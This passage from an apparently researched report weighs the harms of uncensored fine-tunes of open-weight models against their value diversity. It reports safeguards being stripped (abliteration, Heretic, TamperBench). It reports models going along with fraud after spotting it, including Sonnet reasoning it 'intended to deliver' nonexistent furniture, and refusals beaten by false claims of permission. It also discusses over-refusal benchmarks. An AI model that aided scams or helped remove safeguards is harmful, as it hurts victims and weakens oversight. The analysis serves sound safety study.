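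Models did not reliably stop when they recognised the fraud. In 133 conversations, the model acting as seller identified a possible scam in its reasoning or messages, and the buyer still paid. In one of them, Sonnet reasoned that it did "intend to deliver" furniture that did not exist.

Squire warns against treating these rates as estimates for real people. The buyers were models instructed to want the furniture, and they knew they were in a simulation. Because one model played both parts, a high score may reflect a gullible buyer as much as a skilful seller. The test also covers only the conversation, whereas a real scammer needs a marketplace account that survives moderation and a way to move the money. Those obstacles are much the same whichever model writes the messages.

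The two experiments also got different results for closed models, which mostly stopped in the romance scam but often went along with the furniture sale. This may be because Squire's instructions read like an ordinary sales brief. A scammer who can make the job sound innocent has less need for a model with its refusals removed.

### When removing refusals makes a difference

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the most direct test of permissive fine-tunes in fraud. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) put a fixed series of 12 requests to 14 models, including two that other developers had fine-tuned to remove safeguards. The requests followed a romance scam, an identity theft or the impersonation of a chief executive, from planning to avoiding detection. An AI grader scored each answer from one to six.

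The two uncensored models gave ready-to-use material (a score of four or more) in 22.5% of their answers, compared with 5.6% across all 14 models. The uncensored models made up only about one in 15 of the model settings tested, so the other models must have averaged a little over 4%. Removing safeguards was therefore associated with a roughly fivefold increase.

The difference was much smaller for information. Uncensored models gave detailed, hard-to-find guidance in 10.7% of answers, compared with 7.5% overall. An ordinary commercial model from Mistral AI had a slightly higher predicted score than the better of the two uncensored models, as would be expected if removing refusals adds no knowledge. The help could also be poor. One uncensored model told a would-be romance scammer that "the key to creating a believable profile is to be authentic and honest".

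In AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, the two uncensored models produced only about a quarter of the ready-to-use answers, assuming every setting received the same number of prompts. The paper's summary overstates the role of permissive fine-tunes by saying that the most useful answers came "almost entirely" from open-weight models with weakened or removed guardrails. That can be right only if "weakened" also covers ordinary open releases with light safeguards.

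Mai and colleagues did not compare each uncensored model with its own original, so other differences could explain part of the fivefold gap. They also relied on experts' judgement of what a web search would find, rather than running the search. A fraudster could get some of the same benefit by lying to an ordinary model. When the requests included an innocent explanation, such as preparing a talk on security, the average score for ready-to-use material rose by 0.86 points on the six-point scale.

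### What scammers already use

AI-written scams work on real people. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) tested personalised phishing emails on 101 volunteers. Fully automated emails got 54% of recipients to click the link, the same share as emails by human experts. The share was 12% in a control group that received ordinary scam emails. With about 25 people per group on average, the trial could easily have missed a sizeable difference between the experts and the AI. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2026), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues ran longer conversations in which participants did not know whether they were dealing with a person or an AI agent. The AI agent persuaded 46% of participants to comply with its request, compared with 18% for human operators.

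These trials compare AI with human labour, so they show why a scam operation would want a language model but not why it would need a permissive fine-tune. Many operations evidently manage without one. C4ADS, an American research organisation, interviewed scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines and examined two sets of tools they used. Its report *Deceptive by Design* (2026) says that obscure software companies had built ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude into products for scam operations. In a related investigation by the Associated Press and the television programme *Frontline*, carried by DVB (2026), one trafficked worker described using such software to target about 50,000 people in a month. The models behind it were mainly ChatGPT and Gemini, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *How US tech is being used globally to scam Americans of billions*.

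OpenAI's investigations are consistent with this. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to run investment, romance and gambling scams and to impersonate the police. In an earlier report, OpenAI said that the scammers it had banned mostly fitted AI into their existing methods, using it to translate and write messages. OpenAI can see only what happens on its own service, so its reports can't show how many scammers run uncensored models on their own computers. The C4ADS and Associated Press findings are less affected by this problem because those investigations started from the scammers and their software.

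If companies with closed models became much stricter, scammers could switch to ordinary open models before they needed a fine-tune. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) tested agents that operate a phone and found that small, specialised open models carried out harmful tasks about as successfully as commercial ones. Two of the open models ran on a single home graphics card at negligible cost, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost about $0.21 per task.

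### The Grok undressing episode

In late December 2025, users of X, the social network that belonged to xAI, began replying to women's photographs and asking Grok to show the women in bikinis or transparent clothes. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. It extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made in that period. The New York Times estimated that Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The Center did not examine the prompts, so its total may include images of invented people and of people who had agreed to the picture.

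X limited the feature to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026. On 14 January it announced that it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, including for subscribers. Reuters reporters could still get sexualised pictures from Grok in tests published in early February. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January, followed by California's attorney general on 14 January and the European Commission on 26 January. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok.

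No known source of deepfakes made with open models comes near this rate. The 4chan board that Cui, Wu and Zhang studied produced about 390 synthetic sexual images a day. The campaign group's estimate for Grok works out at about 270,000 a day, roughly 700 times as many. This ratio overstates the difference in harm, since many of Grok's pictures showed women in swimwear, while the board existed for sexual images of particular people. The comparison still suggests that convenience affects the number of victims more than removing refusals does. An X user only had to type a reply, whereas someone who wants to run a likeness adapter has to find it, download it and set up the software.

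Closed services are therefore a substitute for permissive fine-tunes when their owners allow this use, and some of the ordinary open image editors that AI Forensics tested probably are too. Photoshop was an important part of the baseline when Kapoor and colleagues assessed such images in 2024. Tools that need only one photograph have since raised that baseline, so permissive fine-tunes now add less harm, although women are no safer as a result.

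However, fine-tunes can produce more explicit pictures than Grok did, including of particular sexual acts, and they let people make them more privately. X could also change Grok for every user at once, though it did so imperfectly, and nobody can do that with an adapter that people have already downloaded.

### Child abuse imagery

Stella Biderman, who heads EleutherAI, said in June 2026 that child abuse imagery was the one clear case in which closed models are safer than open ones. EleutherAI publishes open models, so she had no obvious interest in conceding this.

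A good explanation for the difference is that a company running an image model on its own servers can check every request and picture, close an offender's account and report the user. It can also refuse all requests for sexual images of children with little effect on honest users, because hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to make them, whereas a strict filter on hacking also hinders people who defend computers. The company also doesn't have to let customers train an adapter on photographs of a victim such as Olivia.

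Offenders seem to agree with Biderman, since some of their forums ban members who use cloud services. The main evidence against this view is Grok. Besides the estimated 23,000 sexualised images of children, the Internet Watch Foundation said in January 2026 that its analysts had found criminal images of girls aged about 11 to 13 on a dark-web forum, whose users claimed to have made them with Grok. A company that keeps its model closed has the means to prevent this material but may not use them, so Biderman's view holds for closed services that screen carefully but is doubtful for the rest.

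The marginal harm of a permissive fine-tune depends on what an offender could do with an unmodified open model, which runs on the same laptop without monitoring. Some unmodified models can produce sexual images, and an image-editing model can work from a single photograph of a child. Adapters let offenders show an identified victim repeatedly in new scenes, or depict acts that the original model drew badly. The foundation's analysts have seen offenders share adapters made for these purposes, so the added harm is better documented for this use than for any other. The number of images that would not exist without adapters is unknown.

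### Attacks on computers

Anthropic published its tests of GLM-5.3 in September 2026. The company sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it gains if customers and governments come to see open models as dangerous. That is a reason for other researchers to repeat the tests, which they can do because anyone can download GLM-5.3.

The model's 12% success rate with browser exploits measures skill, which abliteration does not supply. Anthropic's other finding, that the model complied with every harmful request once its restrictions were removed, is the relevant one for permissive fine-tunes. Estimating marginal harm from it requires knowing how often the original model refuses a determined attacker. Cisco Talos found that attackers usually got past a model's safeguards just by claiming to have permission. If that works on GLM-5.3, the abliterated version saves an attacker some effort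 and a few failed attempts. If it does not, the abliterated version gives an unskilled attacker a working tool, and no company can cut off access to it. Sokhansanj's compliance rates don't show whether this works, because they come from plain requests with no attempt to persuade the model.

### Added harm by type

None of these judgements is based on a count of victims. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say that the use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery is well documented, but that systematic data on its prevalence and severity are limited. The last column of the table rates confidence in the judgement about added harm, not how serious the harm is.

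| Harm | Evidence that permissive fine-tunes add to it | Substitutes available | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam messages | Weak. Uncensored models help more with openly criminal requests, but ordinary models will run a scam described as a sale. | Closed chatbots, ordinary open models, human workers | Moderate that the addition is small |
| Sexual images of adults | Moderate. Fine-tunes offer more explicit pictures, likenesses of named people and private use. | Closed services with weak safeguards, ordinary open image editors, Photoshop | Moderate that they add harm, low on how much |
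| Child abuse imagery | Strong. Offenders share adapters trained on identified victims and prefer models that no company can monitor. | Ordinary open models, poorly screened closed services, 3D software | High that they add harm, low on how much |
| Attacks on computers | Suggestive. A capable open model complied with every harmful request once its restrictions were gone. | The original model with a false claim of permission, closed models, existing hacking tools | Low |

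## What permissive fine-tunes have contributed to the variety of AI values

Some permissive fine-tunes try out different values, and a few have attracted many users. But most seem only to remove refusals, and there is little evidence that large developers have learned from the exceptions. It is also much easier for researchers to show that a model's outlook has changed than to show that anyone wanted the change.

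### How many of them try out values

Nobody has counted the value-changing fine-tunes. 10a Labs looked for models whose makers had deliberately removed safeguards, so any value-changing ones are mixed in with the rest of its 3,471 originals. Its data on technique allow a rough estimate of how many were only meant to stop refusing. Makers had abliterated 17% of the originals with a tool that 10a Labs could not identify. Heretic accounts for roughly another 24%, if its share of new models stayed near 54% after its release. On that assumption, at least two-fifths of the originals were edited only to remove refusals. One account, MuXodious, used Heretic on models from 72 families in 79 days, which is too fast for anyone to have designed new values for each.

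Role-play models are harder to classify. Many uncensored models advertise adult role-play, and a chatbot with a new persona or a more relaxed sexual morality has different values in a sense. The popularity of these chatbots may be evidence that adults want erotica from a chatbot, but it is weak evidence of what politics, religion or degree of honesty they want it to have. Explicit role-play and storytelling make up only 92 of the 1,643 GitHub applications that 10a Labs studied, and they average fewer than four stars each.

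Many changes to a model's values don't require a permissive fine-tune. A community could train a model to answer according to its religion, or to write well in a regional language, without making it do anything the original developer had trained it to refuse. A model trained on religious values might refuse more than the original did. The Christian and Muslim models that Hartford hoped for would then be a benefit of open weights, but not of permissive fine-tunes.

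### R1 1776

Perplexity's R1 1776 is a clear example of a fine-tune that changes a model's values. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company identified about 300 topics censored in China and retrained DeepSeek-R1 using about 40,000 prompts. Someone had to decide what counted as a good answer on topics such as Taiwan, but Perplexity did not disclose where the new answers came from.

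Perplexity's Hugging Face page for R1 1776 describes a test with more than 1,000 examples in several languages. People and AI judges looked for evasive or overly sanitised replies. The test measures whether the model answers, which is easier to establish than the company's further claim that the answers are unbiased.

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) tested a smaller version with 70 billion parameters. A copy compressed to eight bits per parameter refused to discuss ten groups of topics, all of which the uncompressed model would discuss. For example, it would not explain the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's developer service had been running the compressed version, a problem it had fixed by 8 April 2025.

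Lin and colleagues found that compressed copies of uncensored models generally behaved like the originals, so R1 1776 may be unusual. But redistributors compress many models, and Hugging Face lists 12 compressed copies of the full-size R1 1776. If the old refusals return in such a copy, its users are judging values the maker thought it had removed.

R1 1776 also added little variety. Rager and colleagues found that two mainstream American models, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, already discussed the subjects that DeepSeek-R1 avoided. R1 1776 mainly benefited people who wanted DeepSeek's reasoning ability in a model they could run themselves, without the Chinese government's restrictions.

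### Models with chosen politics

In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), David Rozado, a researcher who measures political bias in AI, describes three models he built with different politics. He trained LeftWingGPT on 34,434 passages, including articles from *The Atlantic* and *The New Yorker* and extracts from books by left-leaning writers. He trained RightWingGPT on publications such as *National Review* and work by conservative writers such as Roger Scruton. Both training sets also included AI-written answers to political questions. He trained the third model, DepolarizingGPT, on the work of the Institute for Cultural Evolution, a think tank.

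RightWingGPT moved to the right on four political orientation tests. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), Rozado asked models for policy recommendations for the United States and had GPT-4o mini classify them as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. The models trained to be left-wing or right-wing mostly gave the advice their training was meant to produce.

This shows that a modest amount of text can change a chatbot's politics. However, Rozado made the 2024 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so OpenAI kept the weights and could have withdrawn access. Defenders of permissive fine-tunes therefore can't claim that this sort of variety requires open weights. It also doesn't require removing a model's refusals, since a model that still has them can argue for lower taxes.

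*PoliTune* (2024) reports a similar experiment with an open-weight model, Mistral-7B. The training data paired each right-leaning answer with an alternative that another model had written from the Democratic Party's point of view. GPT-4 rated the model's statements from 0 (very left-leaning) to 20 (very right-leaning), and the scores rose during training. The model's answers to the Political Compass questionnaire also moved to the right. These tests measure a model's political position, but not whether conservatives would rather use it.

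### Hermes

The American company Nous Research makes Hermes, a line of models it calls "neutrally-aligned". *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang, 2024) says that the model was trained to follow instructions exactly, unlike commercial models that may refuse on moral grounds, and that for Hermes "there is no such thing as latent thoughtcrime". This is itself a position about values, since it gives the user's wishes priority over most of the model's own objections.

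In *Hermes 4 Technical Report*, Teknium, Jin and colleagues (2025) measured Hermes 4's refusals with their own test, RefusalBench. It has 166 prompts in 32 categories, chosen because leading models usually refuse them. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer was a refusal. Higher scores generally mean fewer refusals, but Nous Research set moral limits on its neutrality by awarding points for refusals in three categories covering harm to minors, human trafficking and self-harm.

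| Model | RefusalBench score |
|---|---|
| Hermes 4, with reasoning | 57.1 |
| Grok 4 | 51.3 |
| Hermes 4, without reasoning | 43.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.7 |
| GPT-4o | 17.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.0 |
| GPT-5 | 11.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.6 |

The largest Hermes 4 is a retrained Llama 3.1 405B, and even without reasoning it scored twice as high as Meta's version. But Grok 4, which comes from a large company, scored not far below Hermes 4's best result, so anyone who wanted a more permissive chatbot in 2025 could get one without a community fine-tune.

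Teknium and colleagues also found Hermes 4 easier to steer than other models. When told to be less flattering, most models changed only their surface politeness, while Hermes 4 also changed its reasoning. It often took on a more consistent persona when they replaced the label "assistant" with "me" in the conversation format. Hermes 4's makers chose these examples themselves and gave no count of how often the effects occurred. If the effects hold up, one steerable model could replace many separate fine-tunes, because each user could describe the outlook they wanted.

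Hermes 4 was also much more expensive than a hobby project. Training the largest version took 71,616 processor-hours, whereas Hartford had rented much slower chips for about a hundred processor-hours. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that a later version with 36 billion parameters scored highest on RefusalBench among popular models. The company trained that version on computers in several data centres connected over the internet, an approach that may eventually make such projects cheaper.

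### Whether mainstream models leave a gap

Variety is worth more if the large developers all offer much the same thing. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended questions to more than 70 models, 50 times each. They converted every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. Among 25 leading models, answers from different models to the same question had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to advertise an iPhone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

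How alarming this is depends on how similar good answers to the same question normally are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, compared pairs of answers that addressed the same question but expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8, the threshold Jiang and colleagues used in the original study. Pairs from that study exceeded the threshold two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Without a comparable set of human answers, nobody can tell how much of it is specific to AI.

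Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the original study's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Of 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% compared time to a river. Others compared it to a pickpocket, a glacier or a candle, so the answers varied somewhat even without fine-tuning, and changing the prompt reliably made them more varied.

Both studies measured ideas and wording more than values. Two models can both compare time to a river and still disagree about abortion.

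The evidence of a gap is better for politics. According to *POW* (2025), Rozado's earlier tests placed 23 of 24 models left of centre. His later study of policy recommendations found that every chat model tested leaned left. Base models leaned the same way but usually less, so the slant probably comes partly from the pretraining text and partly from later training. A conservative who finds mainstream chatbots unsympathetic has some reason to want an alternative. But the large developers don't all share one outlook. *POW* also cites research in which American models often favoured progressive values, while Chinese models differed between their domestic and international versions.

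Complaints that chatbots refuse too much are harder to assess. RefusalBench can't settle them because it uses prompts that leading models usually refuse, and some of those refusals are sensible. A fair test needs both harmless requests that look dangerous and harmful ones, so that a model can't do well by answering everything. *OR-Bench* (2024) uses both. Google's models became much stricter on its harmful prompts between Gemini 1.0 Pro, which answered 21.3% of them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which answered 0.6%. This strictness may or may not come with more refusals of harmless requests. Developers have long since replaced these models, so the 2024 scores can't show whether current chatbots refuse too much.

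### Where the downloads go

If people were finding better variants and copying them, this should be visible in downloads and in records of which models were built from which. Longpre and colleagues tracked Hugging Face downloads from June 2020 to August 2025, counting only downloads of models less than a year old. Small makers can evidently find users, since companies' share of these downloads fell from 69% in the years up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while unaffiliated individuals' share rose from 17% to 39%.

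Model use became less concentrated until 2024, then more concentrated in 2025. DeepSeek and Qwen accounted for 14% of recent downloads, and three accounts that repackage other people's models accounted for more than 22%. These figures cover models of every kind, including permissive fine-tunes. Use is much more concentrated among uncensored models, where five accounts supply most of the downloads. This might mean users have found the best variants, but the success of Hartford's Dolphin models shows it can also mean they chose whatever was easiest to install.

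Longpre and colleagues found that many of the new communities formed around artistic styles for Stable Diffusion. This is good evidence that people will try, share and adapt variants when doing so is easy. It shows that the process works for drawing styles, which people can judge at a glance, but someone might need weeks of conversation to learn whether a chatbot's outlook suits them.

R1 1776 is a small test of whether makers build on a popular change of values. Hugging Face's family tree lists 11 fine-tunes, one merge and one adapter of R1 1776, compared with 285 fine-tunes of DeepSeek-R1. Some makers built on R1 1776, but it did not become the usual starting point for work on DeepSeek-R1.

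### Whether large developers have copied anything

According to the discovery argument, small experiments bring the largest benefit when a big developer learns from them, because the lesson then reaches millions of people. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* may be an example. Soon after Perplexity released R1 1776, Microsoft published its own retrained DeepSeek-R1, which also answered questions on censored subjects. Microsoft trained the model on about 350,000 multilingual examples covering topics with reported biases, plus 110,000 examples from a safety dataset.

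Microsoft compared its version with R1 1776 on 3,300 prompts in 11 languages. Both answered 99.3% of the questions that the original had blocked. (The page for Microsoft's model says it "blocked" 99.3%, evidently by mistake.) By Microsoft's measurements, its version also gave more relevant answers and was better than both R1 1776 and the original at withholding harmful material. R1 1776 did noticeably worse than the original on a mathematics test in Chinese, although Perplexity had reported no loss of reasoning ability.

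At most, Perplexity's R1 1776 inspired Microsoft to make a similar fine-tune of DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft clearly knew about R1 1776, but it did not say that Perplexity's model had prompted its own. Both companies could see that DeepSeek-R1 avoided certain subjects, which is enough to explain why they made similar changes. Perplexity is also an established company, not a hobbyist community, and Microsoft altered another developer's model instead of changing the values of one it had built.

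Popularity may also be a poor guide for developers choosing which of the two models to copy. Hugging Face has listed 57,030 monthly downloads for R1 1776 and 284 for Microsoft's version, even though Microsoft's has stronger protection against harmful requests and did as well or better on every comparison Microsoft reported. The site does not date these counts, so they may cover different months, but the gap is very large. No provider on OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects customers to AI models, had served Microsoft's version since 12 December 2025, according to the marketplace's page *Microsoft AI*.

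Smaller companies do take up community work, as Venice.ai did when it commissioned a model from Hartford. The company bought a product that fitted its existing business, so this is more an example of market demand than of a developer revising its values.

OpenAI's scores on RefusalBench, where a higher score means fewer refusals, suggest that the popularity of uncensored models had not persuaded the company to refuse less, at least up to August 2025. GPT-4o scored 17.7, its successor GPT-5 scored 11.3, and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 5.6. OpenAI might still have relaxed its rules on subjects that the test hardly covers.

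When a large developer loosens its rules on erotica or political argument, community variants are only one possible reason. The company may also be responding to customer complaints or a rival's looser policy, both of which it can observe without looking at Hugging Face. Showing imitation convincingly would require a statement from the company that a particular variant had influenced it, or a copied detail that it was unlikely to have thought of independently. Companies seldom explain such decisions in public, so some influence may have gone unrecorded. Still, the evidence that variants influence large developers is thin, and it would be unwise to weigh a large assumed benefit against documented harm.

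### Variety that nobody copies

Defenders can reply that a variant is worth having even if no developer learns from it. A novelist who writes about murder benefits from a model that doesn't lecture, whether or not anyone else wants one. This argument is close to Hartford's claim that every group is entitled to its own model, and low download counts don't weaken it.

Jiang and colleagues provide some support for this. They had 25 people rate each of a large set of answers, then checked how well AI judges and reward models (programs that score answers during training) matched those ratings. The match was worse for answers that were similar in overall quality but on which people's tastes differed. A chatbot trained with such scores may therefore serve people with unusual tastes badly, even if it pleases people on average. The answers were to open-ended questions, many of them requests for creative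 writing. The same problem is plausible for moral and political outlooks but has not been shown.

The reply is good, but it shifts the claimed benefit from knowledge that everyone can use to the satisfaction of particular users. That benefit is more believable but probably smaller, because only the people who run the model receive it. Like the harm, it also depends on whether those people could get what they want in another way. Many could instruct a steerable model or choose a more permissive commercial chatbot, but others could not, including people who need privacy or live under a government that blocks foreign services. Someone in China who runs the 70-billion-parameter R1 1776 offline can ask about Tiananmen Square without sending the question to any company, as long as compressing the model has not brought back its refusal to answer.

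## Whether developers can remove a dangerous ability and leave values adjustable

A model that refuses to help with a crime usually still has the ability to help, so removing its refusals is enough to make it dangerous. If it had never acquired the ability, other people could change its politics, religion or manners without making that crime easier. Researchers have had some success in keeping models from acquiring dangerous abilities in specialised biology. The same approach does almost nothing to prevent fraud and harassment. For sexual images, it makes abuse somewhat harder but also noticeably limits what lawful users can do.

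Hartford wanted each community to add its own values to a shared foundation, and that would still be possible if the foundation lacked a few dangerous skills. Removing only those skills is also close to the middle course Arditi hoped for.

### Why training a model to refuse is not enough

In August 2026 a team led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit security research group, announced that it could strip the safeguards from all 21 open-weight language models it tested. Saad Hossain, who led the study, said in the university's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that today's defences do not seem strong enough to guarantee that a published model stays safe.

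*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. After tampering, every model scored above 0.74. The researchers counted only attempts that reduced a model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth, so the altered models were still capable as well as willing to comply.

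Five of the 21 were versions of one Llama model that other researchers had hardened against tampering. Only one of the five did noticeably better in the worst case. Hardening had also cut its score on the knowledge test to about 0.18 before any tampering, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary version.

All 21 models had roughly 8 billion parameters or fewer, although the university called them leading models, and some were base models that already refused few requests. Early tests on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, gave similar results.

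Hossain and colleagues also found that training on harmless material can weaken a model's safeguards. A church that trained a chatbot on its sermons might therefore publish a permissive fine-tune by accident. This makes it harder to keep refusals in place while communities experiment with values.

### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the main test of the alternative in *Deep Ignorance*, a project of EleutherAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For some of the models, they first removed documents on biology that might help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a long list, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training set. In a more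 selective version, a second program reviewed the flagged documents used in the last phase of training. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

The team measured what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions about harmless knowledge related to biological threats. Models can raise their scores on such tests by guessing well. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% right on the original version, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

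The filtered models knew much less of this biology, and the team saw no loss in unrelated abilities. When the team tried to teach the missing knowledge back, the models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, so the church could train a model on its sermons without undoing this safeguard.

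The filter does not help when the user supplies the information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each easy for a non-expert to answer after reading the summary of a particular biology paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included that summary. An extra safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, mostly prevented this. But no model's safeguards worked when the researchers both retrained it and gave it the text. The added harm may be limited, since a person who can find the right paper can also read it.

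How much protection 10,000 steps provides depends on how much the retraining and the data cost an attacker. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* estimates that retraining on this scale may cost only tens of dollars. Good training data is probably harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues point out that they took their data from a collection of datasets and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make, even though it was designed to be fairly harmless. However, only one person has to pay, because once somebody restores the ability and posts the result, redistributors can copy it like any other model.

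These models were also small and weaker than other open models of their size, and nobody has shown that the method works as well on a model like GLM-5.3. OpenAI's attempt to filter the training data of gpt-oss was reportedly ineffective.

### Facts and tendencies

Filtering training data seems to work for whole technical fields but not for simple tendencies, such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to manipulate than models trained with it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a small share of the training documents, which a developer can remove, while a model can pick up a general tendency from almost anywhere in the data.

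This mostly helps the discovery argument. A political outlook or a blunt manner is a tendency, so a filter aimed at dangerous biology should leave both adjustable. The team did not test this by giving its filtered models new values, though nothing in its results suggests that doing so would be difficult.

Filtering training data would not prevent most of the harms that permissive fine-tunes cause, because those harms rely on skills that a useful chatbot needs. A romance scam requires fluent, friendly prose and some idea of what lonely people like to hear. The free-furniture scam that Squire tested required only a sales pitch. Removing every document about fraud would also make a model worse at warning people about it.

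Harassment is much the same, because a model that can write an angry letter can also write a threatening one. Leaving racist posts out of GPT-J's training data would not have stopped Kilcher from making GPT-4chan, because he later trained the model on 4chan posts.

Attacks on computers depend on technical knowledge that defenders also need, and *Open Technical Problems* treats it as an open question whether filtering can separate the two uses.

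### Separating children from sexual content

Developers can filter more from the training data of image models. These models can combine concepts that appear only separately in their training data, so a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to produce child abuse imagery even if its training data contained none. Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, therefore recommends removing images of children from training sets that include adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow its guidance.

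Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested whether filtering images of children out of training data prevents a model from generating such material. For legal and ethical reasons, they used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. They trained image models with and without the filter and asked people to judge the models' pictures.

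The best of more than 20 automatic methods detected about 94% of the pictures that showed a child, so it would miss millions in a training set of billions of images. Filtering made the stand-in harder to produce, but a user still needed at most 12 attempts for a 95% chance of success. After further training, a user needed at most one more attempt with the filtered models than with the unfiltered ones.

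The filter made no measurable difference when the researchers adapted a model to depict a specific child. Offenders have made such adapters from pictures of Olivia, so the filter would probably have done little to protect her.

A better detector would not solve the problem. Creţu and colleagues imitated perfect filtering by using a model that predated a certain Pokémon character, so its training data could not have included the character. The model could not draw the character until they trained it further. They conclude that filtering gives "no protection to open-weight models".

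That claim is probably too strong, since having to train a model will put some people off. The stand-in is also much simpler than the real thing, and the researchers accept that a model may be better at producing one than the other. Still, the result is discouraging for the harm that permissive fine-tunes most clearly increase.

Removing the sexual content instead would protect more people. Keeping the classmate's face out of the training data does not protect her, because someone who uses an image editor supplies her face in a photograph, just as the biology questions came with the missing facts. But a nudification tool needs a model that has learned to draw naked bodies, and a developer can at least try to keep a model from learning to do so.

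### Stable Diffusion 2.0

Stability AI trained its first image models, Stable Diffusion 1.x, on barely filtered pictures from the internet, including pornography and some child abuse material. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," its founder, Emad Mostaque, told users, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. For version 2, in November 2022, the company chose to keep images of children in the training data and remove adult content with an automatic filter.

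Some users accused Stability AI of censorship. They objected to the filter, and also to Stable Diffusion 2.0 being worse at depicting celebrities and imitating named artists. Mostaque said the changes affecting celebrities and artists came from the way the new software encoded data (Meyer, 2022, *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*).

Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, later counted the models on Civitai that people had built from each version.

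| Version | Adult content in the training data | Models tagged NSFW | Ratio of NSFW to other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x (August 2022) | Yes | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x (November 2022) | Mostly removed | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL (July 2023) | Apparently yes | 19,015 | 0.69 |

Filtering seems to explain only part of the drop from 37,075 sexual models to 186, because the ratios imply that models for other purposes fell almost as steeply, from about 76,000 to 930. If version 2 had been as popular as version 1 for other purposes, a ratio of 0.20 would have meant about 15,000 sexual models. On that reading, the filter reduced sexual use by around 60%, and people's general lack of interest in version 2 accounts for the rest of the drop.

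The two effects are hard to separate, because the filter was one reason people lost interest. A Reddit user quoted by Kamachee and colleagues said the community had abandoned version 2.0 because it could not make sexual pictures. People who wanted them could keep using version 1, which was still on their computers, so total abuse may not have fallen. The company seems to have resumed training on sexual content with SDXL, though its technical report did not say so.

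An NSFW tag does not indicate abuse. Most sexual image models do not advertise a real person's likeness, so much of what the filter prevented was probably lawful.

### What filtering costs lawful users

The biology filter discarded many harmless documents and affected subjects such as viral vectors, which doctors use in gene therapy. A hospital that wanted a private model for research on these vectors would get a poor one. It could make up some of the loss by putting the relevant papers in the prompt, though attackers can use the same method.

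For image models, who loses out depends on what the developer removes. If it removes pictures of children, a picture-book illustrator needs another tool. One of the filtered models that Creţu and colleagues trained was also worse at drawing playgrounds, and when asked for a mother, the filtered models drew older women. The most sensitive detector wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without children in one dataset. If the developer removes sexual content, adults who want erotic pictures of no real person lose out. Sexual morality is one of the values that people use fine-tunes to explore, so this filter would also limit experiments with AI values.

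Filtering also gives the original developer more power over everyone who builds on its model. Perplexity could make R1 1776 fairly easily, probably because DeepSeek-R1 already contained the facts about Tiananmen Square and only avoided discussing them. If DeepSeek had left those facts out of the training data, Perplexity would have had to teach them. Weidmann feared that a few companies would decide what is acceptable. Their decisions would be harder to reverse if they filtered out an ability than if they trained the model to refuse, because a hobbyist can remove refusals with Heretic. That risk is a good reason to keep filters narrow and to publish what they remove. Developers often do not disclose even how much data they filtered.

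### Who would pay for it

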